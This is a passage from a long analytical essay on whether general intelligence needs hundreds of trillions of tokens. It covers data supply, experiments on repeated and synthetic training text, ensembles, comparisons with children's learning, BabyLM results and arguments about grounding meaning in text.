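But Depue is mostly asking for different data, not a larger total. He argues that models do badly in areas the web covers poorly, and that they would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had equally thorough data. This argument would hold even if models learned far more efficiently, because no model can learn a procedure from text that doesn't describe it. It also gives no reason to think that general intelligence takes any particular number of tokens.

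One reader replied that companies with valuable records have little reason to sell them, since an AI trained on the records could give their expertise to competitors. The reader preferred models that learn on the job inside each company without passing anything back to the developer. Depue's plan assumes such learning will not arrive soon enough to matter.

### Supply compared with the claims

Hundreds of trillions of tokens is about as much as the whole usable public stock can provide if each text is used several times. A developer who respected every login, paywall and robots.txt file might not be able to collect that much. Reaching a few thousand trillion, as in Nesov's estimate for a sparse model the size of a brain, would require private messages and email or a generous rate for converting video into tokens.

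Patel's Skeptic implies a need for 6 × 10^17 tokens, which is 2,000 times the public stock. Educating Silicon estimates that people worldwide say and write about 150 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, recording every conversation and message on Earth would take about 11 years to yield enough. A shortage of this size doesn't refute the Skeptic's estimate, because the Skeptic expects one.

Only cameras could produce so many tokens. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture 2 × 10^17 seconds of video. At 22 tokens per second, that is over 4 × 10^18 tokens, though much of the footage would be of little use because the cameras would be in empty rooms or pockets.

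## Experiments with limited data: repetition, larger models and synthetic text

If fresh text runs out, a developer with spare computing power can train on the same text more times, build a larger model, combine several models, or have a model write new text. Researchers have tested all of these methods by training small models on a limited corpus. They then estimate how much fresh text would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

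### Training on the same text again

Before 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this on more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and trained some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each pass over a corpus teaches a model a little less than the pass before, which led to the formula

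D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have improved the model equally. R\* controls how quickly repetition loses its value, and the team estimated it at about 15.4 from their experiments.

Suppose a developer trains for four epochs on 10 trillion tokens. R is 3, and e^(−3/15.4) is about 0.823, so the three extra passes are worth 15.4 × 0.177, or 2.7, times the original corpus. The 40 trillion training tokens are therefore worth about 37 trillion fresh ones. Sixteen epochs, or 160 trillion training tokens, would be worth 106 trillion fresh ones, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 164 trillion.

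In the largest test, training for four epochs on the same text worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the text with code without harming performance on language tasks.

In the formula, repetition can stop helping but can never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text, and its loss on new text goes up. This happened to some of the team's models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, and the team left many such runs out when fitting the formula.

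Lovelace and colleagues account for overfitting with a separate penalty. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as fresh and then adds

P × R × N/U

to the loss, where P is about 0.023. The penalty depends on how large the model is compared with its supply of unique text. Three extra passes add only 0.003 to the loss of a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, but 0.07 to one with a single unique token per parameter. In the most accurate version, the penalty grows faster than the number of passes.

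This leads to different advice for spending compute when text is scarce. Above a certain compute budget, a developer should build a larger model and make fewer passes over the data. The team tested this by training the model each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
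| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, increasing epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula, which the earlier team had fitted to DeepMind's training runs instead of its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the earlier team's single-epoch models. The constants refitted by Lovelace and colleagues explained 99%, and with them the earlier team's formula also favoured larger models.

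In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026), Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models on fresh text to get a curve of loss against data, then used it to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Five epochs at the usual ratio are therefore worth about three fresh corpora of the same size, compared with 4.5 under the 2023 formula.

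Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong found that larger models do tolerate less when the amount of unique text is fixed, but not when it grows in proportion to model size. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. With 2.5 unique web tokens per parameter, the best number stayed at about 4 for all sizes.

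The kind of text and the order of repetition also matter. Training for twelve epochs instead of one lowered the loss for web text but raised it for computer code. Code is more predictable than prose, and repetition became harmful sooner for more predictable sources. Repeating each part of the corpus many times before moving to the next was much worse than making repeated passes through the whole corpus.

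### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any technique that discourages overfitting. The most important one in these experiments is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, so the model tends to forget quirks that appear in only one or two documents.

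Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, increasing model size soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then tuned weight decay for each size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew. Their best single model matched what ordinary training would achieve with 2.09 times as much data.

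Lovelace and colleagues confirmed that much of this benefit comes from weight decay. Increasing it tenfold reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. But the increase raised the loss of models trained for only one epoch, so a developer with plenty of text has no reason to use such strong weight decay.

Kim and colleagues got a further improvement from ensembles, which are groups of models that average their outputs to make each prediction. The models are the same size and train on the same text, but they start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order, so they make somewhat different mistakes. Averaging partly cancels these out. With enough total parameters, several small models did better than one large one.

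The paper's headline result is that combining all these methods reduces the need for data by a factor of 5.17, a figure extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the need for data by a factor of 3.75. The baseline had already been tuned for the best number of epochs, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

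Kim and colleagues also tried the methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble, because part of its improvement came from processing fewer examples at each training step, a setting that the run on 73 billion tokens didn't use.

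Larger gains have come from the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open competition to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by March 2026 an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, reached a loss for which a standard model would need a billion tokens, ten times as much data. Later work under the same rules raised that factor to about 12.9.

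#### Masking and the SoftQ formula

Another way to prevent overfitting is to hide part of the input. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, researchers trained models on each passage both complete and with random tokens masked. The model had to predict the next token in both versions, so it couldn't rely too much on memorised details of the passage. With strong weight decay already in place, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much unique text would give the same improvement, though masking requires more computation per training step.

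To make that estimate, they needed a formula that fits models trained on scarce data. The Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for parameters and data, fitted poorly because extra text helped large models more than small ones. This makes sense, since a very small model can't absorb all the patterns in the text it already has.

The researchers' alternative, SoftQ, combines the two terms before raising them to a power:

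L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The number ρ controls how sharply the loss switches from being limited by model size to being limited by data. The researchers based this formula, SoftQ, on the idea that models learn many separate skills. They fitted it to models trained on 100 to 300 million unique tokens and used it to predict the losses of five models trained on 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better.

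SoftQ is convincing within that range, but we can't use it to estimate how much data general intelligence needs. At 300 trillion tokens, the fitted formula predicts a loss of 0.77 for an infinitely large model, less than half the minimum loss of 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The two formulas describe different text, but a gap this large more likely means that the SoftQ fit doesn't hold at 300 trillion tokens.

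#### Diffusion models

In 2025, Prabhudesai et al. and Ni et al. reported that diffusion language models learn more from limited text than ordinary language models do. A diffusion model fills in blanks at random positions, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting text in order. Each pass through the data hides different tokens, so the model gets many different exercises from the same passage. If this made models much more efficient with data, developers could get around a shortage of text by switching to diffusion models.

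SoftQ compared models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens and found that most of the advantage disappeared when both types had strong weight decay.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The method for measuring a diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit, so the ordinary model's slightly lower loss doesn't show that it is better. The results were also close for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters. The earlier comparisons had mostly shown that the ordinary models were badly tuned for repeated text.

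### Text written by models

A developer can also use one model to write training text for another. The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents as, for example, encyclopedia entries or questions and answers. The new versions add few facts, but their different wording makes the material harder to memorise word for word. A model can also generate text without a source document. Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale, as in the Nemotron-CC collection.

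Estimates of the value of synthetic text vary widely. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, cite two earlier results. Maini and colleagues (2024) found that rephrased web pages made training about 3 times faster, and Kang and colleagues (2025) found speedups of 5 to 10 times when about 30% of the training text was rephrased. Faster training doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs less human text. It might reach the same loss sooner because the rewritten pages are cleaner, even if the developer has plenty of originals.

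Qin and colleagues compared rephrasing with repetition on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, rephrasing was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. For the largest model, their fitted constants imply that rephrasing is equivalent to adding fresh text at most 0.7 times the size of the original corpus, however many rewrites a developer adds. The limit for repetition is 4 times.

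Extrapolating this trend, the team concluded that rephrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. That may be too pessimistic. They tested only one rewriting model, and a small model's rewrites may contain little that a larger model couldn't have learned from the originals. A more capable rewriting model could explain steps that the original left out, or add knowledge from its own training. But text with such added knowledge draws on a larger corpus that someone had to collect, so it doesn't show that a model needs less human text overall.

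#### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic text is that models trained on other models' output get worse, an effect called model collapse. Suppose one human sentence in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 500,000 sentences. There is a 61% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences would learn nothing about it, and neither would a third trained only on the second's output. Rare topics disappear in this process while common ones survive, and each model's mistakes enter the next one's training text.

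Kim and colleagues cite several papers that found such a decline, including one by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), but they avoided it in their own experiment by keeping the human text. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens of human text. The fresh model outperformed the one that generated the text, reaching a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on human text alone.

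They also trained one new model on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of its advantage, so most of the benefit of an ensemble can be kept with much less compute after training.

Collapse is therefore a danger mainly when synthetic text replaces human text over several generations of models. A developer who keeps the original corpus and adds synthetic text to it can avoid losing the rare material, at least over the single generation that Kim and colleagues tested. Their experiment doesn't show how many generations can safely train on the previous one's output, or how much synthetic text is too much.

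### Whether the gains would hold at scale

If general intelligence needed 300 trillion tokens of fresh text and these gains held for a corpus that large, the requirement would fall as follows.

| Method | Unique tokens in the experiment | Reduction in data | Unique tokens needed instead of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times | 230 trillion |
| Best ensemble trained by Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 3.75 times | 80 trillion |
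| Limit estimated by Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 5.17 times | 58 trillion |
| NanoGPT Slowrun, March 2026 | 100 million | 10 times | 30 trillion |

A tenfold gain would largely solve the supply problem for this version of the claim. It would reduce the requirement to 30 trillion tokens, well below the 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens of usable public text implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The same gain would make little difference to the strongest version, because a tenth of what Patel's Skeptic calls for is still at least 600 times the usable public supply.

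But 30 trillion tokens is 300,000 times as much text as the Slowrun uses. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their gains would hold with more data. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the improvement stayed about the same. The curves they fitted also imply a constant improvement at any scale, though they call these curves noisy.

Computation is a more immediate problem. The Slowrun ensemble had 180 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need 5.4 × 10^15 parameters, 3,000 times the leaked total for GPT-4. Even one pass over the text would take about 10^30 FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4's leaked training compute. That is at least 36 times the computation needed to train a model of the usual size once on 300 trillion fresh tokens, which would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Smaller ensembles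 would need less computation but would probably save less text.

The same proportional saving in data also has less effect on a large model's loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 100 million to a billion tokens lowers the loss by about 1.4, while going from 30 trillion to 300 trillion lowers it by about 0.014. The first number is rough, since the formula comes from runs with at least 5 billion tokens, but the difference is very large. A method that replaced 270 trillion tokens might therefore improve the loss too little to notice, whatever it did for the model's abilities.

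Even the value of simple repetition is uncertain for very large models. According to Qin and colleagues' formula, it shrinks as models grow. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition could add the equivalent of two fresh corpora for a model with 3 billion parameters, but only a fifth of one for a model with a trillion. Chai and Xiong, however, found that model size made little difference once they fixed the number of training tokens per parameter.

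For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, Qin and colleagues' formula implies that no amount of repetition would make the text worth more than about 110 trillion fresh tokens, while Chai and Xiong's implies that five epochs would make it worth over 300 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public text includes the value of repetition, so it also depends on how much repetition adds.

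Chai and Xiong's method is the more reliable of the two because they compared repeated runs directly with measured results on fresh text. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repetition from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the estimated number of tokens. When Chai and Xiong applied that approach to their own runs, they found no consistent relationship between the value of repetition and tokens per parameter, although their direct measurements showed one. However, Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and the largest model behind their formula had 361 million parameters. Applying either formula to a model with 10 trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of more than 10,000.

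Finally, no amount of computation can recover an obscure fact that appears only in documents the developer doesn't have. Qin and colleagues found that average test performance followed the loss closely, whether models had trained on fresh, repeated or rephrased text. This result is encouraging for general ability, but an average over common tests could easily hide gaps in rare knowledge.

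## Comparison with human learners

Even a tenfold saving looks small compared with people, who become generally intelligent on a few hundred million words. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, over 18 years (about 105,000 hours). Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. Meta trained the open model Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, over 140,000 times the 280 million figure. Patel puts the gap at close to a million times, which would require a corpus of about 280 trillion tokens.

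Other estimates of how many words people encounter are similar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age. Even by the highest of these figures, Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 86,000 times as much language as a person encounters by college age.

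The comparison with human learners is the strongest objection to the claim that general intelligence takes hundreds of trillions of tokens. Billions of people have become generally intelligent without that many tokens, so vast data can't be necessary in principle. But the comparison also suggests that present methods use data extremely inefficiently, so a developer limited to them may still need vast data.

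People draw very different conclusions from the gap in sample efficiency between humans and deep learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks much better algorithms exist and that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI, though this guess rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, concludes that general intelligence isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects both views, arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

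### Evolution as pretraining

One such comparison is between a newborn child and an untrained model. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain, and this may have served a similar role to pretraining.

A genome, however, is too small to hold a trained model. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the genome holds at most 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, gives about 700 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes seems to allow a byte per letter.) At two bytes per parameter, the 1.8 trillion parameters that a leak attributed to GPT-4 would take up 3,600 gigabytes, about 5,000 times as much. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it can't contain any particular language, since genes don't vary with the language people speak.

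Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, which define the goals of learning. The learning would still happen within a lifetime.

A compact head start can still save data. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Lee et al. (2026), who first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules, with no human text. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model that first trained on ten times as many tokens of web pages. A program for generating such patterns would easily fit in a genome, but a 1.6-fold speedup closes only a tiny part of a 140,000-fold gap.

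Adults also have a head start from childhood. Dubey et al. (2018) had people play a simple video game, then disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects so that players couldn't recognise them. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under 2 for the original. Much of what looks like fast learning in adults is therefore prior knowledge, so it is unfair to compare them with a program that starts from nothing.

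Patel replies that models need a great deal of data for each new skill even after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. The LessWrong essay points out that trained models can also learn quickly, for instance by using unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. This is a different kind of learning, because reading documentation in a prompt does not change the model's parameters, and the model has to read it again next time. Patel's reply is stronger if general intelligence includes learning that lasts.

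### What children see

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has seen about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, 57 times as much data as a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours.

The LessWrong essay argues that LeCun's estimate of how much data a four-year-old has seen is too high. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same scene. These corrections reduce the estimate to about 9 × 10^13 bytes. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun gives a similar newer figure of roughly 10^14 bytes and says that all the text on the internet comes to about the same amount. The LessWrong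 essay estimates that by age 12 a child has seen 4 to 15 times as much data as there is in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens.

Counting in tokens instead of bytes reverses the result. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per second of video, 18 years of waking sight come to about 8 billion tokens. Its highest rate, 290 tokens per second, gives about 110 billion, which fits Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses. On these figures, Llama 4 Scout was trained on at least 360 times as much data as a person receives. The two counts differ because visual input is repetitive. The optic nerve keeps sending bytes while a baby stares at a wall, but a good video encoder would compress them to almost nothing.

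People born blind provide a better test than either count. Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet he and Patel say that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Neither cites a study. LeCun answers that blind children rely on touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Touch would be a poor substitute for sight if Byrnes's figure is right, but Byrnes didn't check it, and according to a guess in the LessWrong essay, the other senses together might supply as much information as sight.

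Whichever figure is right, a person can lose at least half of their sensory data without becoming less generally intelligent, so the amount can't be very important. Some experience of the physical world may still be essential, since every child has it.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This claim is less convincing, because a deaf child whose family signs can see language all day.

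### Brain size and the tenfold limit

The human brain is also larger than any language model. It has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes LeCun's 2024 comparison of language models with cats. A cat has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all, which is close to the rumoured size of GPT-4.

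Treating a synapse as a parameter is crude, but larger models do need less data to reach the same loss. The LessWrong essay argues, much as Kokotajlo did, that large brains evolved to make up for limited experience.

Patel answers that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. Patel doesn't show the calculation, but it follows from the Chinchilla formula, in which the avoidable loss is A/N^α + B/D^β. In a compute-optimal model,

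α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the avoidable loss is

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large, so that the parameter term disappears. The developer can shrink the corpus from D to D′ until the loss is back where it started:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

B cancels out, and the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The limit is about 8.5 (1.84^3.51) with the original constants and about 7.1 (2.05^2.73) with the refitted ones. The formula contains neither N nor D, so the limit is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. A model as large as a brain would save less data than an infinitely large one. With the refitted constants, going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters reduces the data needed about fourfold. Even the full 7.1-fold reduction would only shrink the gap between Llama 4 Scout and a person from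 a factor of 140,000 to a factor of 20,000.

A larger model can match a smaller one with less training data, but there is a limit to how much data the extra size can save. The limit is higher for models trained on more text than is compute-optimal, because more of their loss comes from being small. An infinitely large model could match GPT-4 with about 12 times less data, going by GPT-4's leaked specifications. It could match Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, with around 10 billion tokens, about 3,400 times fewer. Comparing people with small, heavily trained models therefore exaggerates how much data a given level of performance takes.

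The calculation also depends on adding the parameter and data terms, which newer work disputes. *Skaling* and the SoftQ formula both fit some experiments better by letting the two terms interact. But this may not help the argument from brain size, because in SoftQ, the more sharply the loss switches between being limited by size and being limited by data, the less data a larger model saves.

A more serious weakness is that Patel holds the loss fixed. According to the LessWrong essay, language models in 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. People are generally intelligent without reaching GPT-4's loss, so an AI might not need to reach it either. Nobody knows what loss would be enough for a system that learned as people do.

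### Practising in imagination

Some programs already learn about as fast as people in narrow settings. EfficientZero V2, which Wang et al. described in 2024, learns to predict how a video game responds to its moves and uses those predictions to plan ahead. It also learns more by going back over old games. After the equivalent of two hours' play, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.29 times the human score. It beat the human score in 15 games but failed badly in others. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

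The LessWrong essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version, perhaps with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes objects that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. This comparison is fairer than the usual one between a teenager's lessons and a car company's billions of miles, and people still do better.

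### BabyLM

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. The standard English corpus includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple Wikipedia articles. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited the total number of words used in training, counting repeats, which in most cases allows ten passes over the corpus.

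The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the best results. The table compares them with the scores that *Reading Without a Reader* reports for two Pythia models, which were trained on far more text.

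| Model | Words in training | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 230 billion | 0.74 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 230 billion | 0.81 |
| Individual people | | about 0.9 |

GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Trained on 10 million words, it did as well on basic grammar as a Pythia model trained on 230 billion, or 23,000 times as many. A better method can therefore make up for a very large difference in data, at least on this skill. The result also suggests that small models need little text to learn basic grammar, and that they mostly learn other things from the rest.

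The same models do much worse on harder tests. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench, which covers constructions that children rarely hear but still master. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and a larger corpus didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored only a few points above guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world. The models also couldn't reliably learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the parts of a model responsible for learning from a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 9 to 18 times what an 18-year-old has heard and read. This gap is serious because learning from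 a prompt is the closest thing language models have to the quick learning that people do.

Recent progress has been slow. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT on the language tasks. In the 2026 competition, Edman and Fraser's model (*Qwenfant*, 2026) scored 11 points above the baseline in a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese, and was in first place when they submitted it. But they used a large pretrained model to summarise and translate the training text, so although their own model was trained on few words, it benefited from the pretrained model's much larger corpus.

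Making the training more like childhood has helped surprisingly little. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or from the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences first gave no consistent benefit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that pictures didn't consistently help either, since no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence against the idea that children learn efficiently because they can see, as there were few such entries and the organisers' image data may have held them back.

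Children, unlike language models, may get better at learning as they gain experience. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared children's vocabularies with those of small GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words. Additional experience brought increasing gains for the children but not for the models. If this pattern continues beyond early vocabulary, the gap between people and models would widen with experience.

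### Companies trying to close the gap

Investors have begun to fund new methods intended to close the gap. In January 2026, a San Francisco company called Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build AI that learns from far less data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It is considering new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

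*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October and has no product yet. Part of its work is now on getting more out of Nvidia's chips, which saves computation but not data. Neither article mentions a measured saving in data. The best public result under the NanoGPT Slowrun's rules, a factor of about 12.9, is still thousands of times smaller than the human advantage the company claims.

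Other founders have similar aims. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, started Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Instead of predicting every pixel of a video, LeCun wants models to predict what happens next in abstract terms and ignore unpredictable details.

Tworek's goal of a hundredfold saving in training data would still leave models far less efficient than people. It would cut Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens to 400 billion, which is over 1,400 times what a person takes in by age 18. Yet it would also cut a requirement of 300 trillion tokens to 3 trillion, less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported total. Developers could therefore stop worrying about the supply of text long before their models learned as efficiently as people. Only the largest estimates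 would still exceed the supply, since a hundredth of what Patel's Skeptic calls for is about 20 times the public stock of text.

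## Tests of what models learn from text alone

Even a hundredfold reduction in the text a model needs would not be enough if general intelligence requires something that text doesn't contain. Estimates in trillions of tokens mostly assume that a model's weaknesses come from training on too little text. If some of them come from training on text alone, they would remain even after training on every document in existence.

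In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the quantity of text partly makes up for a model's missing senses, though he still calls a world known only through text "impoverished". A model trains on so much text that it can describe a sunrise persuasively without ever having seen one. Many AI researchers used to consider text a very limited source of information, and animals evolved intelligence without language.

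### The argument that text cannot ground meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text is enough to learn meaning. They distinguish form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. If e is "Open the window", i is an intention about a real window. A text corpus contains only the first half of each pair, so a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn the second half.

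In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It manages small talk, because the replies only have to sound coherent. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, a stock compliment is enough. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an object. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

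A current chatbot would give her usable advice, but this doesn't settle the argument, because current chatbots have also trained on pictures and human feedback. The octopus also had much poorer material than a language model gets. It overheard two people chatting, while a web corpus includes carpentry manuals and physics textbooks. But Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because more definitions only connect words to other words.

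### Colours, directions and a board game

A Chinese dictionary might still show how its words relate to one another. A reader who has never seen red could learn from text that it is closer to orange than to green.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models arrange colour words with how people perceive the colours, and found that the two arrangements corresponded. They considered a perfect match unlikely, because the way people use colour words depends on much besides what they see.

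Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed models what a word such as "left" means in a small grid drawn with text characters, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could handle some directions and colours it had not been shown. If models already learn from text how such words relate to each other, a few examples may be enough to connect the words to the world.

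A board game makes a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what the text leaves out. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on transcripts of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The transcripts list only the squares played, such as A4, and don't include the rules or mention a board. The model still learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. It couldn't have memorised every game, because there are far too many, and it couldn't rely on familiar openings, because it trained on random legal moves.

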